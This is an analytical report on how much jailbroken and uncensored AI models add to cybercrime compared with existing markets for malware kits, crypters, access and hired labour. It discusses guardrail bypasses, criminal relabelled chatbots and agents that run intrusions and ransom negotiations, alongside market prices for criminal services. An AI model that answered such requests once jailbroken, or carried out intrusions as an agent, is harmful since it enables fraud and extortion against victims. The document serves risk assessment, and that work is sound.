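# How much jailbroken AI models add to cybercrime when tools and labour are already for sale

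## What jailbroken models are and what uplift compares

Someone who wants to steal passwords for money, and has a few hundred dollars to start with, can rent a malware kit, which is ready-made malicious software with a control panel, updates and often a support channel. They can also hire a programmer on a criminal forum, or try to get an AI model to write the malware. Kits and hired programmers are part of crime-as-a-service, the trade in which criminals sell or rent tools, access, infrastructure and labour to other criminals. That trade was well established before the first AI chatbots appeared, so an AI model adds to cybercrime only where it gives offenders something better, cheaper or quicker than they could already buy.

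### Guardrails and the ways around them

Companies that offer AI models to the public use guardrails to try to stop the models from helping with crime. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor use so that they can close suspicious accounts. A jailbroken model is one whose guardrails a user has bypassed, so that it answers requests it was trained to refuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) notes that safeguards are improving but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, found that most of the malicious users it studied got models to comply without any sophisticated technique.

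An uncensored model needs no jailbreak, because someone has removed its refusals or it never had any. Its weights, the numbers that make up the model, are free to download. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such models on Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing weights. Testing every model there was impractical, so they traced which models and training data each one was derived from. They identified 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored, and a random check of 84 found no mistakes. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, but it is a general-purpose model released without moderation and people download it for many reasons, so the figure does not measure demand for uncensored models.

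A jailbroken commercial model still runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can patch the weakness or ban the user, but nobody can take back an uncensored model that a criminal runs on their own machine. However, running one takes hardware and know-how, and a threat analyst quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) thought hackers were still more likely to use Claude or ChatGPT for that reason.

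A criminal AI service is a chatbot or tool sold to criminals, usually a jailbroken or uncensored model under a new name. Later services followed the example of WormGPT, which appeared in 2023. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes subscriptions at tens to hundreds of euros a month and regards them as the point at which language models joined the existing crime-as-a-service trade. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* (2025) describes a tool that appeared to be a thin layer over Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Buyers of relabelled models are mostly paying for somebody else's jailbreak, though they may also get some added convenience. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* (2025) found sellers advertising connections to outside tools for sending email or checking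 stolen card numbers.

All of these can be chatbots or agents. A chatbot returns text, so if it writes a program, the user has to save it, run it, make sense of any error messages and come back for corrections. A user who cannot do that is stuck. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, issuing commands, reading the results and trying again. Evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found mostly insignificant gains for people who used 2025 chatbots on hacking exercises. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running April 2026 models solved each of the same exercises in under an hour with little guidance. Unlike some real targets, the exercises had no defenders trying to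 stop the agent.

### From lone hackers to suppliers

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people committed most computer crime, using tools they had built themselves. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe how this changed. The early web brought in newcomers who ran other people's tools without much idea of how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so a second market grew up for help with configuring them, and sellers found they earned more by bundling the tool with the help and charging for the result. From the 2000s the work became more specialised, until one group might only break into networks and another only rent out infected computers.

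Ransomware, which locks a victim's files or threatens to leak them until the victim pays, is a good example of how cybercriminals divide their labour. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, follows an attack from supplier to supplier. The attack often begins with a malware kit called a stealer, which copies the passwords, cookies and card details stored in a victim's browser. Antivirus programs would soon detect the stealer, so its user pays for a crypter, a tool or service that disguises the file. The stolen logins go in bulk to an initial access broker, who sells ready-made entry into hacked organisations. The broker mostly sorts the logins, checking which still work, which belong to businesses, how big the network is and what the company earns, and then resells the promising ones at a much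 higher price.

The buyer is typically an affiliate, an attacker who uses a ransomware group's software and pays the group a share of the ransom. The group supplies a web portal that produces a new copy of the ransomware for each customer, a channel for negotiating with victims and a site for publishing stolen data. The affiliate breaks into the victims' systems. Specialists can then handle cash-out, which is turning stolen data, accounts or cryptocurrency into spendable money. One person may do several of these jobs but doesn't need to be able to do them all.

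### Three comparisons

Uplift is the difference between two outcomes for the same offender:

uplift = outcome with the model − outcome with the best alternative

The idea of uplift predates the word's current popularity. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging openly released models by their "marginal risk", meaning the risk they add to what exists without them, and noted that malware needed its own analysis. Later studies have disagreed more about what to use as the baseline than about whether to subtract one.

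Uplift can be measured against an offender who has only a computer and what they already know. It can also be measured against one who has web search, which provides tutorials, published attack code and leaked malware, or against the market baseline, in which the offender without AI may also buy tools and hire people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do "human uplift studies". Web search is the natural comparison in these experiments because researchers can give volunteers access to it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use a slightly broader comparison, defining harmful uplift against documents, search engines and "commodity software already available". Their definition does not mention hired labour or stolen access.

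Suppose 100 novices each have $300 and a month to get a password stealer running undetected on a test computer, and 60 of them succeed using a jailbroken model.

| Alternative to the model | Succeed with the alternative | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2 | 60 | 58 | 30 |
| Web search | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| Market baseline (rented kit and crypter) | 58 | 60 | 2 | 1.03 |

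The same model in every row multiplies the success rate by thirty compared with no help, but helps only two more people in a hundred succeed compared with the market. A trial would need thousands of participants in each group to tell the smaller difference from chance. If the rented kit had worked for 70 novices, the difference would have been minus ten, and the model would have added nothing for anyone choosing sensibly, since a person with a model can still rent the kit. Success rates also leave out price. If the model costs $20 and the kit $250, an offender who would do equally well with either saves money by using the model, and can spend the saving on more attacks.

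Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio to the difference because it allows comparison between tasks measured in different units. When people without AI score zero on a task, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. This is sensible for biological weapons, which nobody sells as a service, but it would raise false alarms for malware. A novice who fails with only a search engine would count as newly dangerous when given AI, even though they could already have rented the same capability.

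However, the market baseline should account for fraud and restricted access. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) reports that markets that vanish with their customers' money remain endemic, and that trade is moving to smaller communities whose administrators vet new members. A newcomer without a reputation may get a worse deal than an established buyer, or no deal. Uplift should therefore be measured against the best alternative the particular offender could obtain, which for some beginners may be closer to web search than to what the markets advertise.

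### Four kinds of uplift, three kinds of offender

Getting a program to run is not yet a crime, let alone a loss to anybody. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the yearly harm from a type of attack into four factors:

expected harm = offenders × attacks per offender × chance of success × harm per success

Uplift can take four forms. A model may draw in people who would otherwise never have started, or save working criminals time that they spend on more attacks. It may also make an attack more likely to succeed, for example by disguising malware better, or let the attacker take on richer victims. These effects multiply, so a 20 per cent rise in each would slightly more than double the total (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07). But ten times as many novices make little difference if almost none of them ever gets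 paid.

In the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The estimates came from experts and from language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their baseline is still useful because it already includes the market for tools. They take the level of harm with little or no use of AI from threat intelligence and past cases, in which criminals were free to buy tools.

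The best alternative also depends on who the offender is. Novices have little money and no contacts, and without a model they would use a cheap kit or leaked code, or give up. Working criminals, such as ransomware affiliates or fraud crews, already have suppliers they know, so a model's advantage would have to be in price or speed. Skilled groups have their own developers. According to the NCSC, the gang behind the Conti ransomware provided its own tools and operating procedures and is understood to have paid most of its operators a salary, so a model would have helped only if it did better than the gang's own staff.

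Among the users Cisco Talos observed in 2026, novices produced malicious tools with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users built things that Talos calls "astonishing". Uplift is the difference between what each group achieved with a jailbroken model and what it would have achieved anyway, so an impressive tool from a skilled programmer doesn't show that advanced users gained more.

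### Why informed people expect opposite things

One expectation is that little will change, because code was never scarce. The NCSC considers ransomware easy to write, and anyone can use the leaked source code of LockBit 3.0 and Conti, two of the best-known ransomware families. Hughes and colleagues call coding a fairly marginal skill in the cybercrime economy. They argue that dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out holds criminal businesses back, and their study of underground forums found little disruption so far. They use the term "Vibercrime" for a future in which chatbots help with programming and bring in some newcomers, but the business of crime stays the same.

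They call the opposite future the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one criminal with AI agents does what used to take a chain of suppliers. Some evidence supports this view too. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic concluded that working across every stage of an attack is no longer limited to the most sophisticated attackers. However, the sample covered only accounts from one provider with enough detail to analyse, and asking for help with a stage of an attack doesn't mean carrying it out. Axios reports a ransomware attack in which a lone hacker left most of the work to agents, including the negotiation with the victim, though the model may have made up the payment address.

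People who disagree about how much jailbroken models add to cybercrime are partly talking about different products. A chatbot that writes code competes with programmers and malware kits. An agent that breaks into a network, moves through it and negotiates the ransom also competes with access brokers and affiliates. According to the NCSC, affiliates keep the larger share of the ransom because they have more skill and do more of the work, while the group that supplies the software takes the smaller share. If ransomware criminals price their own labour correctly, an agent that could carry out intrusions cheaply would replace more valuable work than a chatbot that only writes code.

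*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) takes a position in between. It predicts "capability packaging", in which many criminals may use AI-enhanced services that produce phishing kits, adapt published attack code and guide them once they are inside a network, though they will not discover new flaws in the core of an operating system. Europol already sees ransomware groups adding AI features to attract affiliates. Such packaging would make uplift harder to see, because the gain would reach the buyer as a better or cheaper kit. It would also blur the market baseline, since a trial comparing a model with a rented kit might be comparing two models.

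## Pricing what criminals can already buy

To establish the market baseline for a crime, an assessor lists what the offender would need to buy, finds out what that offender would pay for each item, and estimates how often the purchase works. Prices are the difficult part because outsiders rarely see sales and mostly see adverts, which show only asking prices. Sometimes researchers have better evidence, such as buyers' feedback, a leaked payroll, or ransom payments traced through Bitcoin's public ledger.

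### Crypters and the people who write them

Some of the best recent price data is on crypters. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 491 threads from January 2020 to August 2025 on a large Russian-language forum. The researchers selected threads with a word for crypter in the title, used a language model to extract the prices and the type of seller, and had people review the results.

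At the cheap end, an automated service charges $5 to disguise one file, or $109 a month for unlimited files. Sellers who do the work by hand ask $500 to $1,000 a week. One long-running subscription costs $3,000 a month, and some sellers advertise prices of $8,000 to $12,000 a month for a disguise that no other customer uses.

The expensive offers exist because sharing a disguise is risky. Once antivirus companies learn to recognise it in one customer's malware, they can catch every other customer's too. So sellers renew their disguises, sometimes every 24 to 48 hours, and the $5 service advertises a refresh every four hours. Some guarantee that a file will go undetected for three to seven days, and redo it free if it doesn't. Subscribers are paying for this upkeep as much as for the software. A model that disguises a file once competes with the $5 service, but to replace a subscription it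 would have to disguise the file again whenever antivirus programs learned to detect it.

Buyers running malware campaigns typically had $500 to $3,000 a month to spend. Others had given up on the services on sale, which they complained were too slow, too unreliable or shared with too many people. They offered $5,000 to $15,000 a month for a developer who would work full-time for them alone. Jeannot and colleagues could not check whether anyone paid these sums or whether the products worked.

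### Wages and ransom shares at Conti

The Conti ransomware gang's internal chats are better evidence of what criminals pay. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked them in February 2022, and they went back to mid-2020. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read more than 168,000 of the messages, labelled the 666 Bitcoin addresses they found as salary, expenses or ransom, and traced the payments.

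In one message, a manager gives the monthly pay budget for his part of the gang. The main team of 52 people cost $97,447, or about $1,870 each. Sixteen reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, cost $23,347, or about $1,460 each. Six researchers averaged roughly $2,080, and four people who gathered intelligence from public sources averaged $2,250. Some of the gang's leaders received far more than these averages.

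The forum adverts for crypter developers offer several times as much. They are mostly more recent, the jobs require a scarce skill and exclusive service, and the eventual wage may be lower than the advertised offer. But Conti also recruited more cheaply by advertising on ordinary Russian job and freelance sites for C++ programmers, web developers, system administrators and designers. Some recruits did not know what their employer did, and a programmer who believes the job is legal has no reason to charge extra for the risk of prison. When these recruits asked why they had to take their pay in cryptocurrency and talk only over encrypted chat, managers deceived them or gave vague answers.

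Conti could not disguise every job this way. When it wanted people who could get past security software inside victims' networks, or people who owned networks of infected computers, it advertised on a forum where ransomware was welcome. So criminals may pay close to an ordinary wage for ordinary programming, and a premium mainly for work that nobody could mistake for a normal job.

Gray and colleagues also worked out how Conti divided ransoms. From 17 of the 32 confirmed payment addresses, the money went directly to two wallets in an exact proportion. The smaller share, which they take to be the gang's, ranged from 5 to 40 per cent and was most often 20 per cent, with the rest going to the affiliate. Under this arrangement, an affiliate needs no money up front for the ransomware. At the 20 per cent rate, an affiliate who used a model to write a replacement would save at most a fifth of each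 ransom and would lose the gang's payment portal and leak site.

### Older prices and what they are good for

For many other goods, the academic figures are older. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues gathered prices in 2015 from a decade of research and their own investigations. Their main purpose was to map who depends on whom, and they distinguish "profit centers", which take money from victims, from "support centers", which sell to other criminals.

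One example is a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk from a seller who pays for internet addresses, SIM cards to receive verification texts, and workers to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. The spammer also needs web hosting, a card payment processor and a handbag supplier. If one of these suppliers disappears or raises its prices, the whole business may become unprofitable. If an AI model wrote the spammer's messages for free, the spammer would still have to pay for everything else.

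CAPTCHA solving also shows that automation doesn't always beat cheap labour. One seller advertised software that solved Yahoo's puzzles 48 to 50 per cent of the time and Hotmail's 25 to 30 per cent. Human solvers cost as little as $1 per thousand puzzles and were right more than 98 per cent of the time. Websites kept changing the puzzles, so maintaining the software cost more than paying people.

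Pay-per-install services sell access to infected computers in bulk. The customer supplies malware, and the service installs it on as many machines as the customer has paid for. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues wrote programs that imitated the software four such services used to fetch their customers' malware, and collected more than a million files between August 2010 and February 2011. The files included 12 of the 20 most common malware families of the time, which is stronger evidence that criminals buy these services than adverts would be. Customers changed the disguise on their malware every 11 days on average, and in some families twice a day. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a later study of openly run networks, found that makers of nuisance programs such as ad injectors paid $0.10 to $1.50 per install.

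| What the offender buys | Price | Period | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise for malware, monthly subscription | $20 to $3,000 | 2020–2025 | Forum adverts, Jeannot and colleagues |
| Full-time crypter developer | $5,000 to $15,000 a month | 2020–2025 | Job offers on the same forum |
| Ransomware gang's technical staff | about $1,460 to $2,250 a month on average | 2020–2022 | Leaked budget, Gray and colleagues |
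| Ransomware as an affiliate | 5 to 40% of the ransom, most often 20% | 2020–2022 | Traced payments, Gray and colleagues |
| Malware kit for stealing bank logins | about $1,000 to $10,000 | before 2015 | Earlier research, Thomas and colleagues |
| Denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic | $10 a month (small) to $200 a day (very large) | before 2015 | Earlier research, Thomas and colleagues |
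| A thousand infected computers | $7 to $180, depending on country | about 2010 | Prices advertised by services, Caballero and colleagues |

Only the crypter and developer prices in the table run into 2025. The older ones are still useful for comparing relative prices (a British or American computer cost more than ten times as much as one in the least popular countries), but someone assessing a model today needs current quotes for the stealer, attack service or network access it might replace. Even a current average is of limited use for network access, because brokers' prices depend on the victim. The quote has to match the kind of organisation the offender would attack.

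### How much of a crime is for sale

*Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a beginner could buy a whole crime in parts, as price lists can make it seem. It examined eight anonymous online markets, from Silk Road in 2011 to AlphaBay in 2017, and drew on the economics of "make or buy". A business buys a component if it is standard and any supplier will do, but makes it or hires someone to make it if it has to fit one particular job, because switching suppliers is then difficult. Anonymous markets suit standard goods because buyer and seller may never deal with each other again. If cybercrime had become a trade in standard parts, that trade should have been visible there.

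They trained a program to sort about 44,000 listings by the part of a crime each one served. They estimated sales by counting buyers' feedback, reasoning that only someone who had bought a product could review it. Over the whole period, goods meant for other criminals brought in a little over $8 million. About $7.9 million of this came from cash-out, mostly stolen card details. Malware brought in $57,598, remote-access tools $16,070, and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) $17,603. The median malware listing cost $5.45. They found nothing for sale in some categories, including customer support for victims.

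Van Wegberg and colleagues compare these sums with an FBI figure of more than $1 billion for ransomware in 2016. If the parts on sale had been enough to start a ransomware business, such profits should have attracted many more buyers. They conclude that "commoditization is a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed" and that newcomers still faced bottlenecks. However, they could not see subscriptions, affiliate schemes or private deals, which make up much of the serious trade.

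*Entanglement* (2022) suggests another reason markets list so few services. Much of the work in cybercrime requires computing skill but not secrecy, so criminals can hire for it outside the underground. Conti's job adverts fit this explanation well. Searching only criminal forums would therefore make skilled help look scarcer than it is, and a jailbroken model look more useful than it is.

The price researchers find also depends on where they look. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found a median price of $100 for an exploit on forums that were mostly open to anyone. In a Russian market whose administrators vetted every member, the median was $2,000. The goods also differed, because sellers on the open forums tended to repackage existing exploits. An assessor who used the $100 figure for the better exploits in the Russian market would underestimate their price by a factor of twenty.

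Sellers on anonymous markets who run out of stock often leave the listing up and raise the price so high that nobody will order, so some listed prices are not real asking prices. Van Wegberg and colleagues examined listings at over $5,000 and found one with the comment "good product for $10". Estimating its sales by multiplying the number of reviews by the listed price would have overstated them by a factor of at least 500.

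### Fraud among sellers and the cost of trust

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio questioned whether the open criminal markets of the time worked. They noticed that stolen card numbers sold for between 50 cents and $12, even when the card had thousands of dollars of credit. They thought prices were so low because most buyers expected to be cheated.

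The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which sellers know whether a used car is good and buyers don't. Suppose goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above the quality of their goods, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5 times as much, so both would gain from every sale. But buyers can't see the quality. At a price *p*, only sellers whose goods are worth less than *p* will offer them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, and a buyer will pay at most 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. This is less than the asking price for any *p*, so nobody trades.

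Criminal goods fit the model better than used cars do. A seller can sell the same stolen login to ten people, and a phishing kit may secretly send its author a copy of everything it collects. In the chat channels that Herley and Florêncio discuss, payments were irreversible and an exposed cheat could return under a new nickname. They describe losses to these cheats, known as "rippers", as a tax on every purchase. In their worked example, a card number costs $3.50, and a genuine one yields $35 on average after the banks have blocked most of the fraud. If buyers insist on doubling their money, they need $7 back for every number they buy, which implies that one number in five is genuine and 80 per cent are bad. That figure depends on two guesses, about how much fraud the banks block and how much profit buyers expect. If a genuine card yielded $17.50, 60 per cent would be bad.

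Fraud also makes the total of advertised prices a poor measure of the market's size. The security company Symantec had estimated that the card numbers it saw on offer, with a total asking price of $163 million, were potentially worth $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the numbers sold and that buyers doubled their money. This gave $82 million, which they still considered high.

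Criminal forums have since built safeguards that the old chat channels lacked. On the forum that Jeannot and colleagues studied, moderators close suspect sellers' threads until they pay a deposit, usually between $500 and $1,800. A guarantor settles disputes and holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. These safeguards help explain why crypters still sell even though the lemons argument predicts that the trade should collapse. They haven't eliminated fraud, though, and experienced members of the forum estimated that most crypter sellers were scammers or did poor work. Jeannot and colleagues also cite a mediocre service for disguising Android malware that still took in an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 over six months.

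*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) lists "structural trust deficits" among the constraints on criminals who want to adopt new technology. The point comes from Jonathan Lusthaus, a sociologist who studies how cybercriminals cooperate. Overcoming this mistrust is harder for some criminals than for others. Joining the crypter forum costs $200. New sellers offer free samples to build a reputation, but one gave them only to members who already had a good one. People who need a crypter only once are the most exposed to fraud because they have no regular supplier. Herley and Florêncio expected this split, in which organised groups avoid the tax by trading with people they know and newcomers pay it in the open market. Researchers mostly see the prices that newcomers face, and an established gang may get better goods for less.

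### The effective price

An assessor can put price, effort and fraud into one figure:

effective price = (list price + search and set-up cost) / probability that the product works

Dividing the price by the probability that a kit works accounts for failures. If half of all kits don't work, a buyer will need two on average to get one that does.

A $200 malware kit might work half the time and take five hours to find and set up. If the offender's time is worth $10 an hour, slightly less than the hourly cost of Conti's main team assuming a 170-hour month, the kit's effective price is ($200 + $50) / 0.5 = $500. A $20 model subscription might produce code quickly, but with faults that take the offender 40 hours to fix. If the offender then succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the effective price is ($20 + $400) / 0.7 = $600, which makes the model more expensive than the kit despite its lower purchase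 price.

The result depends heavily on what the offender's time is worth:

| Value of one hour | Kit | Model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 | $29 |
| $10 | $500 | $600 |
| $30 | $700 | $1,743 |

The choice depends on what the buyer's time is worth, so a teenager with nothing else to do would choose the model, while a working criminal would buy the kit. It depends equally on how long the model's code takes to repair. At $10 an hour, the two options cost the same if repairs take 33 hours. If an agent that tests and fixes its own code cut that to five hours, the model's effective price would fall to $100. An assessor should therefore measure repair time carefully, since the subscription fee has little effect on the comparison.

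The formula gives an average, and some situations need a different calculation. If a guarantor refunds the $200 whenever a kit fails, the buyer loses only the time spent on duds, and the effective price drops from $500 to $300. The average doesn't apply to an offender with only $300 in total, who can't afford a second kit after an unrefunded dud and so has a 50 per cent chance of success.

The formula also treats each attempt as independent of the last. This is reasonable for kits from different sellers but less so for a model, because someone who couldn't repair its code this month probably can't next month either. For that person, the chance of getting working code is close to zero, so a low subscription price makes no difference. "Works" also needs a definition that suits the crime. For someone who wants passwords, a stealer hasn't worked if every antivirus program detects it, even if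 it runs on a test machine.

### Where the market leaves room for AI

The market is weakest at supplying things that only one customer wants. About one in seven of the listings that van Wegberg and colleagues collected were custom orders for a single buyer, and they earned $5.8 million. That total overstates the demand for custom code, since it includes plane tickets and stolen cards from a particular country. But the forum users who offer $5,000 a month or more for their own crypter developer clearly want something they can't find ready-made. A model that could do that developer's job would replace a salary, so it could save far more money than one that replaced a $5 listing. It would save less for a gang that can hire unsuspecting programmers at ordinary wages.

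Jailbroken models could also add to what criminals can already buy by repeatedly disguising malware, because criminals keep needing new disguises and a shared one is detected sooner. Suppose a $109 monthly subscription to a disguising service takes five hours to find and set up and works half the time. If the user's time is worth $10 an hour, the effective price is $318. If the malware needs a new disguise every two days, someone using a $20 model has to produce 15 a month. At three hours each, this costs $470, even if every attempt succeeds. The model is cheaper only if each disguise takes less than about two hours, including the time to check that antivirus programs miss it.

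Offenders who don't read English or Russian may also have less to choose from. Thomas and colleagues note that language barriers create separate markets, and that most research covers the Russian and East European ones. Even on the Russian-language forum in the crypter study, 65 per cent of posts were in English. A model can explain a tool or write code for someone whose language has few sellers. But much of this help needs no jailbreak, because an offender can use an ordinary translation program to read adverts and bargain with sellers.

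Buyers whom nobody trusts may, in theory, have the most to gain from AI models. An AI company doesn't ask for a reputation before it sells a subscription, and it won't disappear with the money, although it may close the account. (Criminal AI services bring back the risk of fraud, and a later section covers their prices.) But these buyers are often beginners, who can also use free scripts. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum users got little from AI coding tools compared with such scripts, and that many valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge they gained from them. If a beginner can get a free script running in an afternoon, an AI model can save them only a few hours.

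## Breaking a crime into steps and finding the one that limits it

To estimate how much extra crime a cheaper crypter or programmer would cause, an assessor needs to know more than current prices. The assessor lists every step of the crime and looks for the limiting step, the one whose cost, scarcity or failure rate sets how much of that crime happens. A cheaper crypter might add a lot of crime if offenders were short of good ones, but it would add very little if they had plenty and couldn't find anyone to move the money.

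### Crimes as scripts

Criminologists call a step-by-step account of this kind, from preparation to spending the money, a crime script. Cornish, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), borrowed the idea from cognitive scientists, who had suggested that people know how to behave in a restaurant because they have learned a script: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish thought offenders learn routines in much the same way, and that writing them out would reveal more points where someone could intervene.

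Cornish's "universal script" is a general template for the steps of a crime, from preparation to the offender's exit. An analyst who has to fill in every step will notice if one is blank. Professional car theft, for example, involves stealing the car, hiding it, disguising it, finding a buyer and handing it over. Cornish said the police tended to concentrate on the disguise, because identifying stolen cars was their job. People who evaluate AI models could make a similar mistake by concentrating on code, since it is much easier to test whether a program runs than whether a stranger can be trusted to launder money.

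Cornish also warned against scripts that are too general. Stealing a car for a joyride and stealing one for export begin alike but need different skills, tools and contacts. Cornish advised starting from one real case and widening the script only as similar cases came in. "Malware crime" is therefore too broad a category to have a single limiting step. Stealing browser passwords to sell in bulk and locking a company's files for ransom need separate scripts.

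Researchers have no agreed method for building a crime script. Hutchings and Holt (2015), in *A crime script analysis of the online stolen data market*, used forum posts and mention that other researchers have used interviews, surveys and court cases. Each source leaves something out. Court files cover only the offenders the police caught. Experienced offenders do some steps so automatically that they may forget to mention them in an interview. Forum posts show what people were willing to write in public, so Hutchings and Holt could read adverts and complaints but saw little of the bargaining, and sellers rarely explained how they laundered money. Cornish suggested also asking offenders about crimes they had attempted or abandoned, and these failures are probably the most useful evidence for finding the limiting step.

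### Two scripts

*Your files have been encrypted* (Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2023) sets out a crime script, or step-by-step account, of ransomware attacks, based on 44 court documents and interviews with ten experts. In the script, a group first invests time and money in its malware and infrastructure, and outsources some of the work. It then enters the victim's systems through security weaknesses, deals with the victim, sometimes providing customer service, and launders the payment through cryptocurrency exchanges or mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where they came from.

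Only the first of these steps is mainly about writing code. Breaking in takes tools, but also somebody to operate them or a broker who will sell access. Negotiation is labour. Outsourcing and laundering depend on trust, because the other party could keep the money or talk to the police.

The victim's decision to pay is also a step, and the offender doesn't control it. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Falling victim to ransomware* summarises an experiment in which 445 owners and managers of small and medium-sized Dutch firms considered an imaginary attack. They were generally unlikely to pay. They were more likely to if they had no backup or if a security company advised it, but whether they could afford the ransom seemed to make no difference. People may act differently in a real attack. Still, better-written ransomware would not change the security company's advice, and finding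 and destroying the backups is part of the intrusion.

The script for stolen data covers more of the business side. Hutchings and Holt analysed 1,889 exchanges from 2007 to 2012 on ten Russian-language and three English-language forums, and sorted what people did into the nine scenes of Cornish's template. The last column below is this report's judgement of what each scene mainly requires, based on their descriptions.

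| Scene | What buyers and sellers do | Mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up accounts, hide their identity, choose a forum, learn the trade | Knowledge, some labour |
| Entry | Learn the forum's slang and rules | Labour |
| Pre-condition | Obtain data by hacking, phishing or copying cards, or buy it to resell | Code, hardware or a supplier |
| Instrumental pre-condition | Advertise, and let moderators test the goods | Labour and trust |
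| Instrumental initiation | Share news of arrests, negotiate | Trust |
| Instrumental actualisation | Pay, often through a guarantor who holds the money | Trust |
| Doing | Deliver the data, cards or service | Labour |
| Post-condition | Protect their reputation, turn data into money | Labour and trust |
| Exit | Launder the proceeds | Trust |

Code matters most in one of the nine scenes. Hutchings and Holt concluded that stealing the data could be technically complex, but that selling and misusing it resembled other illegal trades. Some of the work was entirely physical. Sellers of cloned cards in Eastern Europe sent them with train conductors, apparently because the post was slow.

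Counting scenes is only a start, because one difficult scene can stop an otherwise easy crime. The forums contain some better clues to what was scarce. Fifteen long tutorials explained for free how to stay anonymous, although some of the advice was wrong. But many people were advertising for someone to cash out their stolen data. One person who offered to receive and resell fraudulently bought goods kept half the resale price, and a laundering service charged 25 to 30 per cent. These are asking prices from more than a decade ago, but criminals don't offer such large shares for something they can easily do themselves.

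Beginners did lack somebody willing to answer their questions, which a chatbot can do. Hutchings and Holt found 33 people asking for specialist knowledge, ten adverts for paid lessons and two people offering themselves as apprentices. A tutorial warned newcomers not to message established criminals for help, because nearly all of them would ignore the message.

### Where the limit has been

The best-known search for a limiting step is *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), which followed the spam business from the email to the sale. The researchers studied three months of spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, and made more than 100 purchases to see who handled the orders and payments (Dark Reading, *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*). Savage (2013), one of the researchers, said they were looking for the resource with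 the largest effect on profits and the highest cost of switching to another supplier.

Payment processing fitted that description. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95 per cent of spam advertising products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), and spammers rarely changed banks. The Azerbaijani bank processed over 60 per cent of the researchers' own purchases, according to the project page at ICIR, a Berkeley internet research centre. Most spammers depended on one of those three banks to get paid, however good their emails were.

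That doesn't prove that closing the three banks would have ended spam, and Virus Bulletin warned against concluding so because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. A few providers may dominate a step because nobody else will do it, or because nobody has yet needed an alternative. Savage's question about switching costs helps distinguish these cases, but only an actual disruption would show which one applies.

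Herley and Florêncio, the Microsoft researchers who questioned the value of stolen card numbers, later made a similar argument about stolen bank passwords. Banks can usually reverse a transfer made with a stolen password, so thieves need money mules. These people receive the transfer into their own accounts and send the money on in a form that can't be recalled. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule loses the money. Mules are therefore hard to recruit and quickly used up, and Herley and Florêncio concluded that the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal. If a thief already has more passwords than mules, a model that helps steal more passwords will only add to the passwords the thief can't use.

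In other cases, the limiting step has been dull, repetitive work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) describes an underground economy that has industrialised around shared infrastructure. An earlier version of the study, *Crime is boring*, attributes much of the tedious maintenance to poorly paid contractors. Someone has to keep the servers running and help customers who can't get the product to work, and some people burn out and withdraw their services even when the software is fine. This is evidence against the importance of code, but AI could still matter because chatbots already answer customers for legitimate companies.

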